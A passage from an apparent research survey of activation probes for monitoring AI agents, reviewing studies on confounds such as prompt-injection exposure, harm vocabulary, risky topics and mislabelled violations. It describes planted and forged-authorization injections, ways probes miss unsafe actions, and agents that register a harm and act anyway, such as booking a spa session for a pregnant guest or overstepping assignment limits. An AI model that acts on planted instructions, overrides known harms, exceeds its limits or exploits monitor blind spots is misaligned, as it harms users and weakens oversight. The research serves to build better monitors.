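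Bhandari and Lingthep show why experiments have to control for confidence. Output-level confidence was nearly useless for predicting DeepSeek-Coder's success, but it was better than a probe at identifying wrong calls on AgentDojo. Neither result settles how well output-level confidence would rank unsafe actions.

### The studies side by side

The studies differ in what they predict and what they hold fixed, so a higher number in one row of the table doesn't mean a better monitor.

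| Study | What is predicted | When activations are read | What is held fixed | Probe, and best text baseline | Confidence controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyazi and colleagues, after the decisive fact | A later violation | Before the agent responds to the fact | Model and template | 0.58; text 0.55 | No |
| Fayyazi and colleagues, before the call | A violation, against the same action when authorized | After the reasoning, before the command | Model, template and action | 0.92; text 0.95 | No |
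| Fayyazi and colleagues, unseen families | The same | The same | The same | 0.81; text 0.95 on a subset, without training | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether policy forbids a proposed call | Before the choice of a call | The scenario, presented as a judgment and as a choice | 0.76–0.88; no text baseline in the main results | No, though preference was measured |
| Jiao and Anderson | Which version of a pair is unsafe | After the finished trajectory | Every message and the final call | 0.94–0.98 within pairs; guards' verdicts 0.5 or below | No |
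| Mammen and colleagues | Success at the task | Over all commands in a run | Model and type of task | 0.65–0.84; no text baseline | No, used only as a rival score |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | A wrong tool call | Before the agent writes anything in the step | Model and type of attack | 0.43–0.73; no text baseline | No, used only as a rival score |

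## What the probes may be reading instead of the coming action

Unsafe actions differ from safe ones in other ways too. They may follow an attack, involve alarming words or come up in risky kinds of work. Any of these differences can produce a high AUROC even if the probe has no information about what the agent will do next. The twins in CAPE-Bench remove several of these cues, but most probe studies have no twins, and their results depend on which cues they left in.

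### Whether the agent has read an attack

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Exposure means that the agent has read the planted instruction, and commitment means that it goes on to act on it. Agents ignore many planted instructions, so a monitor that only detects exposure will stop many harmless actions.

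*Exposure Is Not Commitment* measured the two separately, mainly in the small model Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo's office tasks. Combining 40 user tasks with six planted instructions gave 240 attacked cases, and the same 40 tasks without an attack gave 40 clean ones. In one attacked case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and text planted in the calendar tells the agent to send an email first. The model chose a tool call in each case, but the call was never run. A case counted as unsafe if the call named a tool listed as unsafe for that attack. Of the attacked cases, 141 were unsafe and 99 were safe.

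Each case had three steps. The model made the tool call at the third, and the probe had to predict that call from activations at the first two. The probe compared a case's activations with the average for unsafe cases and the average for all other cases. Trained this way, it detected exposure to an attack perfectly, scoring every attacked-but-safe case above every clean one. But its AUROC was only 0.67 for separating the 141 attacked cases in which the model complied from the 99 in which it did not. At its alarm threshold, it flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the tool call, along with all 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 18 of the 40 clean ones.

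The composition of the comparison group explains much of this. "Everything else" meant 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 40 clean ones. A detector that outputs 1 after an attack and 0 otherwise ranks every unsafe case above the 40 clean ones and ties with the other 99, so its AUROC is

(40 + ½ × 99) / 139 = 0.64

without any information about compliance. With 900 clean cases instead of 40, the same detector would score (900 + 49.5) / 999, or 0.95. Researchers can thus raise a probe's AUROC just by adding more harmless runs to the benchmark.

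The study then trained new probes on only the attacked cases, so the probes could not use exposure to an attack to tell cases apart. The table gives the results for Qwen and for two other models tested on a larger set of attacks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe / attacked but safe / clean cases | 141 / 99 / 40 | 167 / 313 / 40 | 201 / 279 / 40 |
| Trained on unsafe against everything else: detecting exposure | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.957 |
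| The same probe: predicting compliance | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.785 |
| Trained on attacked cases only: predicting compliance | 0.853 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| Word-frequency baseline, trained on the same cases | 0.855 | 0.945 | 0.921 |
| Probe, on user tasks absent from training | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.905 |
| Word-frequency baseline, on the same new tasks | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.905 |

About half of Qwen's improvement from 0.67 to 0.85 comes from a better classifier. The 0.67 came from a simple probe that compares averages, and the 0.85 came from a logistic regression. The simple probe reached 0.76 when retrained on attacked cases only, so changing the comparison group added about 0.09 and changing the classifier added the other 0.09.

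Mistral's first probe ranked clean cases above attacked-but-safe ones, the reverse of Qwen's. The make-up of the data may partly explain this, since 89% of Mistral's safe cases contained an attack and a probe would have gained little by detecting exposure. It doesn't fully determine what a probe learns, though, because 87% of OLMo's safe cases also contained an attack, and OLMo's probe learned to detect both exposure and compliance. A researcher therefore has to test for exposure and commitment separately in each model.

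The probes scored lower on new tasks because, in the first round of tests, the same user task could appear in both the training and the test data, so a probe could learn which tasks tend to go wrong. Separating the tasks lowered the score of Qwen's probe by about 0.06 and that of the word-frequency baseline by slightly more. Even before this drop, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe cases also flagged 34% of the cases where the agent was attacked but acted safely.

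Qwen's own predictions had the same weakness as the first probe. The model rated attacked-but-safe cases above clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 when asked how likely it was that the text contained an attack, but only 0.615 when asked how likely it was to comply. A model's stated forecast that an attack is present may therefore be of little use in predicting whether the agent will fall for it.

Even saying that a probe "detects an attack" can overstate what it does. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a model that operates websites from screenshots. A probe separated screenshots containing a banner with a malicious instruction from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, in the same position, font and colour. The probe separated gibberish from clean screenshots just as well, but could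 not tell the real attacks from the gibberish (AUROC 0.489).

The probe scored somewhat better, 0.718, at ranking malicious banners above banners with harmless instructions. It may therefore have used some of the banners' content, although the comparison used only 20 test runs and five harmless texts. For attacks hidden in text instead of images, the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier using four simple numbers scored perfectly. One of those numbers was the prompt's added length relative to its clean version. An operator wouldn't have the clean version, but any test that creates attacks by adding text to clean prompts is open to this shortcut.

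### Harm words and typical phrasing

Probes may also be reading the prompt's vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed from the prompts. It concludes that the probes act as sophisticated keyword counters.

The drop is too large for that explanation alone. An AUROC below 0.10 is far worse than chance, and reversing the scores would raise it above 0.90. The probes clearly depended on the keywords, but the activations must still have differed systematically between the two groups after the deletion, perhaps because it left the malicious prompts shorter or less natural.

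Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, took more care to keep the altered text natural. They trained probes to separate malicious from benign requests, and the probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was over 95% accurate in most cases. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious requests but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as benign.

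After a further rewrite changed the phrasing of the now harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Much of what the probes had learned was therefore how people phrase requests in collections of malicious prompts. This also explains why they caught only 0% to 43% of the malicious requests in two datasets they weren't trained on, depending on the model and the training data.

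The probes also responded to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. Not all probes have this weakness. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports false alarms on at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions in any of five models. Wang and colleagues read the last token at the last layer, while Schwarz chose an earlier layer by its performance and took the highest value of each entry in the activation vector over all tokens. The two studies also set their alarm thresholds differently, so it is unclear which of these choices explains the difference in false alarms.

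A probe that scores text as it arrives may be especially prone to such errors, because a single technical term can push its score over the threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes such false alarms on legitimate questions that contain sensitive biological terms. The paper's remedy is to train the probe to combine evidence from several parts of the text before raising an alarm. This could make the probe miss an agent's unsafe deletion, because the fact that makes the deletion unsafe may appear in only one line.

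The best counter-evidence comes from robot instructions whose danger doesn't depend on harm words. For example, a robot could be told to put a metal or plastic bowl in a microwave or on a hot stove. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave or the plastic bowl on the stove is dangerous, but the other two combinations are safe. Each bowl and each place appears in one safe instruction and one dangerous one, so no single word is enough to tell them apart.

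Researchers built a set of 10,000 instructions with balanced combinations of objects and places. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.497, and a probe on the model's embedding layer, where each vector depends only on its own token, scored 0.500. A probe at a later layer scored 0.718 on groups of instructions held out from training. The same procedure scored 0.398 with labels that had no physical basis, so the method alone did not produce the 0.718.

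The activations must therefore contain something about how an object and a place combine. Beating a word-frequency classifier is a weak test, because such a classifier adds up evidence from separate words and could not have solved this task even in principle. Language models asked to judge the same instructions are a stronger comparison. On 2,000 instructions, the probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe instructions) of 67%, compared with 54% to 58% for models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. However, the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples. The label also describes the instruction, not whether the model would carry it out.

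### Risky topics and legitimate work

A probe that doesn't rely on harm words could still detect only that the topic is risky. Analysing malware after a break-in and adapting it for a new attack involve the same topic and much the same vocabulary. Schwarz tested whether probes can tell such cases apart. Language models wrote pairs of requests with the same topic and similar framing, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. Schwarz reviewed and labelled the requests by hand. The main set had 70 pairs.

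The probes were built by contrasting 100 harmful requests with 100 everyday ones, a broader contrast than the matched pairs. Across five models, their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on new requests of the same broad kinds, but 0.70 to 0.86 on the matched pairs. At thresholds set on the broad data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught all 70 harmful requests and flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate ones.

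Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose the threshold using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was between 23% and 33%. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

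The activations still contain the distinction. Probes trained on the matched pairs themselves reached 0.98 or more on held-out pairs in the three models tested, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two further sets of pairs. Schwarz also tried a reference collection of 4,082 requests in 43 categories, which contained none of the pairs. One method, fitted to 3,008 of these requests, reached 0.95 to 0.97. The original probes therefore failed because of what they had learned to separate and how, and better training data fixed most of the problem.

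Text classifiers show how much of the distinction is visible in the wording. A word-frequency classifier trained on the broad data fell from 0.976 to 0.535 on the matched pairs, a larger drop than for any of the activation probes. When trained on matched pairs, it reached 0.955. Activations carried over from broad data to matched pairs better than word counts did, but most of that advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on matched pairs.

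The labels rest on one person's judgement. As a check, Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol label all 900 requests from the four sets without seeing the original labels, and it agreed on 94%. The labels also cover only what a request expresses, not whether the sender really has permission to analyse the malware. For an agent deleting a table, permission often determines whether the action is safe. The closest test of this for agents is CAPE-Bench, which compares unauthorized actions with the same actions when authorized.

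A probe trained on broad data might respond to the topic of deleting company records. It would then give the database agent's deletion of the invoices a high score whether the lawsuit was pending or over, and the operator would have to block both deletions or allow both.

### Whether the agent has settled on a course

Activations can also reflect how firmly an agent has settled on what it is doing. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, measured this by running an agent several times on the same question and comparing its activations at the same step of each run:

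Sim = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the runs have converged on one way of proceeding, Sim should be close to 1.

Llama-3.1-70B answered each of 100 questions ten times by searching for documents. Higher similarity at the fourth step went with less variation in the length of the runs, with a correlation of −0.35. The same relationship appeared in two other models and, more strongly, on a second set of questions. A monitor could predict from only three partial runs whether an agent's behaviour on a question would be stable, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

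Similarity did not predict whether the agent was right. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent mostly answered correctly with 21 that it mostly got wrong but usually answered the same way. Average similarity differed by only 0.03 between the groups, and their values overlapped. Ordinary probes trained to predict whether an individual run was correct did no better, scoring from 0.34 to 0.56. These probes had little variation to learn from, because the agent got 64 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time.

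The researchers also told the agent, after three steps, to commit to a strategy before going on. Its runs varied 28% less than when it was given a neutral text of the same length, and similarity rose, but accuracy did not improve. The reduction in variation compared with an agent given no added text was within statistical uncertainty.

Much of the similarity came from the retrieved documents. Document similarity predicted the stability of the runs better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for document similarity, the activations had no measurable relationship with stability. There was also no relationship on the harder half of the questions.

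This measure needs several runs, so it isn't a probe in the usual sense, but it suggests a problem for probes. Suppose the agents in the training data hesitated before most permitted deletions but not before forbidden ones. A probe could then separate the two groups by how settled the agent was, and it would fail on an agent that was equally settled before both kinds of deletion.

### Signs of ordinary mistakes

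A company may have thousands of recorded tool errors and hardly any recorded violations, so it would help if a probe trained on the errors also worked under attack. Bhandari and Lingthep's probes provide a test of this transfer because they were trained on attack-free runs. In the larger Qwen model, the probe's score fell to 0.43 only when an attack tried to override the system's instructions. The same probe scored 0.70 in other attack-free runs, 0.70 when the attack was a planted instruction and 0.73 when it was a poisoned tool.

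The probes also scored lowest under the override condition in the two other models, at 0.58 and 0.62. The output-level scores did not fail in the same way. In the larger Qwen model under the override, token entropy scored 0.76 and disagreement among four sampled calls scored 0.73.

Bhandari and Lingthep do not identify the cause. The probe may have learned the signs of ordinary trouble, such as an unclear request or a tool with many inputs. A call that is wrong because an attacker ordered it may have none of these signs. Entropy still worked, so the model must have been less certain, on average, when it wrote the wrong calls. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to actions that are both unsafe and confident, because ordinary signs of trouble and entropy might both be useless for detecting them.

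### What a tie with a text baseline means

In several of these experiments, a classifier that only counts words does as well as a probe. Such a tie has a precise meaning. Let x be all the text the agent has read and written before the action. The model computes its activations from that text, so h = G(x) for some fixed function G. If Y records whether the coming action is unsafe, then

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

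where I(Y; h) is the amount of information that h carries about Y. Pre-action activations can never contain information about the action that isn't already in the text. Anyone with a copy of the model could compute h from x and apply the probe.

A probe can offer easier access to information in the text. The model has already done a great deal of computation on the text, so a fact that takes careful reading to extract from it might be available from the activations with a simple weighted sum. If a probe beats a strong text baseline, the activations have made accessible something that the baseline could not extract. If the two tie, the information was already available to a reader of the text, and the result gives no evidence of privileged internal access, meaning information about the agent's coming action that is not in its transcript.

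A tie doesn't prove that the probe itself counts words, because two methods with the same AUROC can make errors on different cases. If they do, combining them should help. Schwarz tested whether activations improved on text classifiers when both were trained on matched pairs, and found no measurable gain in any of three models.

The probe's advantage over text-based methods depends heavily on which baseline is used. On new tasks in the AgentDojo study, the probe scored 0.80 and a simple word-counting method scored 0.67. A better method, which gives more weight to distinctive words and word pairs, scored 0.78, nearly matching the probe. A study with only the word-counting baseline would have reported privileged access despite little sign of it.

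Probes and word counts that tie on familiar material might still differ on new material, since word counts could depend more on the details of a benchmark. The AgentDojo study tested this by applying monitors trained on the office tasks to attacks with different wording and to travel bookings. The simple probe that compares averages beat the better text baseline on travel, 0.84 to 0.72, but there were only 15 unsafe cases. On the newly worded attacks it trailed, 0.76 to 0.79. With both sets combined, both monitors scored 0.72, and the logistic probe that had done best on the original tasks fell to 0.53.

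A probe that only matches a monitor reading the agent's text can still be useful, because it takes little compute and can work when the operator's monitoring system cannot store or display that text for privacy reasons. In the AgentDojo study, a rule that took even less compute checked each written call against the list of unsafe tools. It caught all 141 cases before anything ran, but this was guaranteed because the same list defined which calls were unsafe. The rule would not work for the invoices, because the agent uses the same tool for permitted and forbidden deletions.

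### Controls for confident actions

Keeping only the confident actions does not remove these cues. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 40 unsafe and 760 safe actions were above the confidence threshold. Suppose the agent had read an attack before all 40 unsafe actions and before 60 of the safe ones. A detector of attacks would rank each unsafe action above 700 safe ones and tie with the other 60, for a within-confidence AUROC of

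(700 + ½ × 60) / 760 = 0.96

It would still have no information about which attacks the agent would follow. Among the 40 unsafe and 60 safe actions that came after an attack, its AUROC would be exactly 0.50.

Each cue therefore needs its own control, applied to the confident actions.

| Cue | Control among confident actions | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Compare only cases in which the agent read an attack | The same planted request to delete the invoices is in both runs, and the agent complies in one |
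| Harm words and phrasing | Use the same words on both sides, and test on wording absent from training | One note says that the lawsuit is over and the audit is not, the other that the audit is over and the lawsuit is not |
| Risky topic | Compare the same action with and without permission | The agent deletes the invoice table both times |
| Settledness | Match cases on how often repeated runs lead to the same action | The agent makes each deletion in 19 of 20 reruns |
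| Ordinary mistakes | Compare only actions that accomplish the task | Both deletions free the expected space |
| Difficulty and run length | Compare the same task at the same step | Both deletions come at step 12 |

The settledness control is needed even when stated confidence is high. An agent might report 95% confidence before each of two deletions, but make one in every rerun and the other in only half. If forbidden deletions happened to be the more settled ones, a probe could separate them from permitted deletions of equal stated confidence by detecting only how settled they were.

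Researchers can't hold everything fixed, however, because identical text gives identical activations. Some fact in the text has to differ between the safe and unsafe cases, and a text baseline can use that fact too. Researchers should train the baseline on the same pairs as the probe and score it on the same confident actions.

These restrictions also quickly reduce the number of usable cases. With 240 attacked cases, the AgentDojo study's 95% interval for the probe's lead over the text baseline on new tasks ran from −0.10 to 0.11. Such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of independent cases. Narrowing this one to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,000 attacked cases in which the agent was also confident, drawn from many more than 40 user tasks.

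## Why a signal may be absent or missed

Suppose a company trains a probe on its database agent's activations and gets a null result, meaning that the probe ranks forbidden deletions above permitted ones no better than chance. The activations may contain no signal because the fact that makes a deletion unsafe never reached the model. But the same result can occur when a signal is present, if the probe reads the wrong token, deletions are mislabelled, or the test includes too few of them.

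### What activations cannot contain

A model computes its activations from its context and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of safety probes for command-line agents, the context consists of the initial task, the agent's earlier actions and what the environment returned. A fact that is in neither the context nor the weights cannot affect the activations.

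If the company's lawyers decided in a meeting to keep the invoices but nobody wrote it down, the agent's activations before the deletion are the same as if the meeting had never happened, so no probe can tell the two situations apart. For the same reason, Fayyazi and colleagues' probes scored no better than chance in CAPE-Bench before the agent had read the decisive fact. Knowledge from training can sometimes fill such a gap. If the law requires companies to keep invoices for several years, the model may have learned this, and its activations could carry a warning without any note.

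Chance also limits how well a probe can predict violations. Agents usually choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs can have identical text and activations until one stops the servers and the other asks for permission. Suppose half of an agent's runs have a 20% chance of ending in a violation and the other half have a 5% chance. A probe that estimates these chances perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.67, because most of the riskier runs still turn out harmless. This may be why the CAPE-Bench probe scored only 0.58 just after the decisive fact.

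### The argument that harm lies outside the text

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the fact that makes an action unsafe is always out of the model's reach. Their argument has five steps:

1. The harm of a text is in the text. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a classifier can learn to recognise it from examples.
2. The harm of an action depends on authority and provenance. Authority is what the user has permitted. If auth(a) is the set of permissions that action a uses and A is the set that the user granted, the action oversteps when auth(a) is not contained in A. Provenance is where the instruction came from, such as the user or a stranger who planted it in a document.
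3. Neither authority nor provenance appears in the text of the action. A command to delete user 7731 is the same string whether or not the user permitted it.
4. The model does not see them in its input either, because both belong to the surrounding system.
5. Training on inputs and outputs therefore cannot make a model's actions safe. Software outside the model has to check each action against a record of what the user granted.

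If a permitted deletion and a forbidden one use the same command, any monitor that reads only the command gives both the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The fourth step is an empirical claim about what an agent has read, and it is often false. In CAPE-Bench, the servers' record explicitly shows whether the agent may stop them. A probe on the agent's activations, which depend on the whole context, separated violations from authorized instances of the same action with an AUROC of about 0.92. Even when an action's harm depends on whether it is permitted, the harm can be detected from activations if the permission is in the context.

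Li and Zhao support the fourth step with evidence that models overstep even when nobody is attacking them. In one set of tests they cite, the strongest model chose wrongly more than a third of the time when asked to select a skill. They attribute this to missing information about authority. But in 13% of CAPE-Bench episodes, Gemma-4 acted against the decisive fact after reading it, so overstepping doesn't show that the limit was missing from the input. Their explanation is more convincing for companies that keep permissions in a separate access system that the agent never reads.

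A probe can miss unsafe actions when an attacker forges the user's authorization. Fayyazi and colleagues applied their CAPE-Bench probe, without retraining, to AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions signed in the user's name. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the probe flagged only 7% of gpt-oss's calls that followed a planted instruction. The figure for Gemma-4 was 9%, even with a warning in its prompt not to obey such text. gpt-oss gave a reason for doubt in its reasoning before only 2% of these calls. The researchers conclude that their probe detects whether the model treats an action as unauthorized, and that a forged signature changes how the model treats it.

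That null result for provenance is specific to one probe. The researchers fitted a new probe of the same kind to tool calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks, and it separated calls that followed a planted instruction from other calls of the same tool with an AUROC of 0.92 for Gemma-4 and 0.94 for gpt-oss. The activations did differ, but training on the original data had not produced a probe that detected the difference.

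### Missing, unconnected and overridden facts

These results suggest dividing unsafe actions into three kinds by what happened to the deciding fact. This division is an inference, since none of the studies sorted unsafe actions this way and tested a probe on each kind.

| The deciding fact is | In the database example | Expected result for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the context and the weights | The agent never opened the file with the note about the lawsuit | Null |
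| Present, but the model does not connect it to the action | The agent read the note, but its computation before the deletion doesn't relate the note to the invoice table | Null, or weak |
| Connected to the action, then overridden | The agent registers that the note covers the invoices and deletes them anyway | Positive |

When an agent lacks the fact that makes an action unsafe, a probe is guaranteed to find no signal only if the test matches safe and unsafe cases on everything the agent has seen. In ordinary data, a probe could detect that the agent never looked the fact up. Fayyazi and colleagues ran open models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In two thirds of gpt-oss's forbidden cancellations, the model had never read the reservation it cancelled. A probe could learn to flag cancellations made without a prior check, but a simple rule applied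 to the log could flag them too.

A model's activations may contain a fact without connecting it to the action. A probe trained to detect the fact may then succeed while a probe for the unsafe action fails. The closest evidence comes from another τ²-bench test, in which Fayyazi and colleagues gave agents the history of another model's conversation with a customer, stopping just before a change that the airline's rules forbade. At 99 such points, gpt-oss made a forbidden change 40% of the time and Gemma-4 15%. Probes trained on these decision points scored 0.15 and 0.29, and Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the activations held no linear signal that the action was forbidden.

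An absent signal should score about 0.5, however, so this result does not clearly show that the signal is absent. Probes tested on held-out parts of a small dataset can score below chance for statistical reasons alone. A further experiment better supports the explanation. When the researchers added a question about whether the change was allowed, along with the correct answer that it was not, neither model went ahead at any of the 99 points. The agents had apparently not worked out from the rules that the change was forbidden.

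An overridden fact should give a positive result, as it did in CAPE-Bench. A text monitor may also succeed in this case, since an agent that connects the note to the invoices often writes this in its reasoning. A probe would have an advantage only if the model made the connection without writing it down.

Restricting a test to confident actions can change the mix of the three kinds of unsafe action, so the same probe on the same agent could look useful or nearly useless depending on which question the operator asks about confidence. An agent that never saw the note has no reason to doubt that the deletion is permitted, while one that overrides the note may report low confidence when asked about permission. Suppose that 100 unsafe deletions include 30 with a missing fact, 30 with an unconnected fact and 40 with an overridden fact, and that a probe's AUROCs for these groups, against the same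 safe deletions, are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.70. If the operator keeps only the deletions that the agent is confident are permitted, and this removes 30 of the 40 overridden cases and no others, the AUROC falls to 0.59. If the operator instead keeps the deletions that the agent is confident will work, all 100 may remain, leaving the AUROC at 0.70.

### Recognising a harm and committing it anyway

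A knowing violation is an unsafe action that an agent takes even though the model identifies it as unsafe or unauthorized, either when asked or in its own reasoning. Such actions should leave a signal in the activations, but they are easy to overcount because a model may identify a harm when asked about it but not detect it while acting.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SEAM*, using agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In one task, a user asks the agent to handle an email request to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another lists the hot tub at 40 °C. No single page reveals a problem, because the harm comes from booking this session for this person. In a matched safe version, the water is 32 °C. The researchers took the outcomes from the booking site's log.

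They also showed the models the relevant pages separately and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless versions. As agents, they carried out 18–51% of the harms. They had answered "stop" for 81–89% of the harms they carried out, only slightly below the share for all harmful tasks, so their answers poorly predicted which harms they would carry out as agents.

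Models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out at most 3.6% of the harms, but for three of the five configurations this was partly because they left much of the harmless work undone.

The agents' own reasoning is better evidence of what they registered while acting. One DeepSeek model with reasoning wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking in 81–87% of its harmful runs. In one run, an agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then booked the scan. If the written reasoning reflects what drove the action, the facts in these runs were overridden. Another version of the model, without reasoning, did not mention the fact about the person in 98.8% of its harmful runs. Models without reasoning could report the fact when asked but were much worse at judging whether it made the booking harmful, which suggests that the fact was often unconnected.

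Zhou and colleagues also restarted runs at the review page, where the next click confirms the booking, and asked the agent whether it should carry out the action. It answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the record on the booking site, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. The 90–97% from the separate test therefore greatly overstates how often the harm was active in the model's processing at the review page.

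The agent's design may explain the very low figure for emails. The agent received the text of a page only as an image, and the software kept just the current screenshot and the two before it. The agent's earlier reasoning was not in its input either. By the review page, an email from several screens back had probably dropped out of the context, unless the agent had copied the relevant fact into one of its replies. If the fact was missing from the context, even a perfect probe could not have found it in the activations at that page.

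A warning in the user's instruction stopped the agents far more often than the same sentence in an email. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the channel the warning came through, but much of it could also come from the instruction staying in the context while screenshots disappear.

The researchers did not read any activations, so a probe's performance on these agents is unknown. The division of facts implies that a probe would find no signal at the review page for facts that have left the context, but a clear signal in runs where the agent has just written that the booking is dangerous. The database agent could have the same problem as the spa agent if its software trims old tool results, because the note about the lawsuit may be gone from the context by the time the agent deletes the invoices.

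### Reading the wrong token or layer

Even when the activations contain a warning, it may not be where the probe reads. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on three models to separate plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes detected about 95% of new, plainly worded harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% when longer, misleading text surrounded the same kind of request.

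Doda then scored the earlier tokens with the same probes. For 279 of the missed prompts, the original request could be located within the longer text. In all 279, the score was high at the request and low at the last token. This suggests that the warning signal was present at the request but had faded by the last token, the position the probes had originally used.

The high scores alone are weak evidence, because scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token flagged every harmless test question as well as every harmful prompt. This method had helped Kramár and colleagues with long prompts, so it may work only for probes trained for it.

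A method that compared the whole sequence of activations with typical harmful and harmless sequences caught 90–95% of the prompts that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged fewer harmless questions than those probes did (6–15%, compared with 23–36%). A monitor could therefore use the warning, but only by tracking how the activations changed over the prompt.

A monitor for an agent would make the corresponding mistake if it read the activations only at the token before the deletion, many steps after the agent opened the note. The monitor could also read the activations when the agent opens the note and carry the result forward. But it would then have to work out for itself which table the note refers to, or it would raise an alarm before every later deletion.

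A signal can also be missed because of the layer tested. Several of the agent studies found stronger signals in the middle of the model than at the end, so finding no signal in the last layer alone is weak evidence that none exists. The result can also depend on how the activations are read. The logit lens showed no warning before confident factual errors, although trained probes detected one. Researchers should compare layers on separate development data, since picking the best of 80 layers on the test data can make noise look like a signal.

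### Patterns that a linear probe cannot find

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and some patterns can't be detected that way. Suppose the agent can delete either the invoices or the audit logs, and a note says that one of the two must be kept. Let u be 1 if the agent is about to delete the invoices and −1 if it is about to delete the logs. Let v be 1 if the note protects the invoices and −1 if it protects the logs. The deletion is unsafe when u and v are equal, and no weighted sum of u and v can separate those cases from the safe ones.

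If the activations contain u and v as separate entries, the probe's score is w₁u + w₂v + b. The two unsafe cases score b ± (w₁ + w₂), and the two safe cases score b ± (w₁ − w₂). Both pairs are centred on b, so whichever pair is more spread out, the unsafe case scores higher in exactly half of the four comparisons between an unsafe and a safe case. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for every choice of weights, even though the activations contain everything needed to identify the unsafe deletions. A probe that could use the product uv would separate the unsafe cases from the safe ones perfectly.

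This is one way an unconnected fact could produce a null result. If the model had combined the two facts, it might have stored the combination in a form that a linear probe could read. A nonlinear probe can combine the facts even if the model has not. Its output would be useful to an operator but would not show that the model had represented the deletion as forbidden.

A larger probe does not always detect more. Doda's probes first compressed the activations to 64 numbers. Keeping 1,024 numbers instead raised detection of the surrounded requests from 72% to 78% in one model and from 87% to 88% in another, but lowered it from 64% to 56% in the third. The larger probes tested for the same kind of pattern, so these results don't rule out a nonlinear signal.

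CAPE-Bench contains a false negative. Fayyazi and colleagues trained an additional probe to read the decisive fact at the moment of the violation. Its success rate was 0.94 for Muse but only 0.03 for gpt-oss. Some trace of the fact, or of what the agent had concluded from it, must still have been present in gpt-oss's activations, because the probe for violations worked on gpt-oss too, and the decisive fact was the only original difference between the two versions.

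### Mislabelled actions

Wrong labels pull a probe's measured AUROC towards 0.5. Let π be the share of "safe" cases that are really unsafe, and ρ the share of "unsafe" cases that are really safe. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true group, then

A(measured) − ½ = (A(true) − ½)(1 − π − ρ)

An automatic check can miss many violations. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Its automatic check confirmed a violation only when the agent submitted a secret string that it had obtained by overstepping those limits. A language-model judge found 331 violations that this check had missed, out of 558 in total. In 46 of these 331, the agent never submitted the string, but its appearance in a tool's output confirms the judge's verdict. For the other 285, the judge's verdict is the only evidence.

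Suppose a check misses violations at this rate, 59%, in 400 runs of which 100 are unsafe. It labels 41 runs unsafe and 359 safe, but 59 of the runs labelled safe are violations, so π is 0.16. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.75. Missed violations therefore lower the measured AUROC only slightly when violations are rare, although they leave fewer unsafe runs to measure it with. Labelling safe runs as unsafe lowers it more. If half of the runs labelled unsafe were actually safe and the other labels were right, the same probe's measured AUROC would be 0.65.

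Labelling errors can do more damage when they are not random. If a check flags only completed violations, the probe's unsafe training examples all come from agents that succeeded, and the probe may miss an agent that takes a forbidden step but fails to complete the violation. The environment therefore has to record each forbidden step as well as the final result.

### Too few cases

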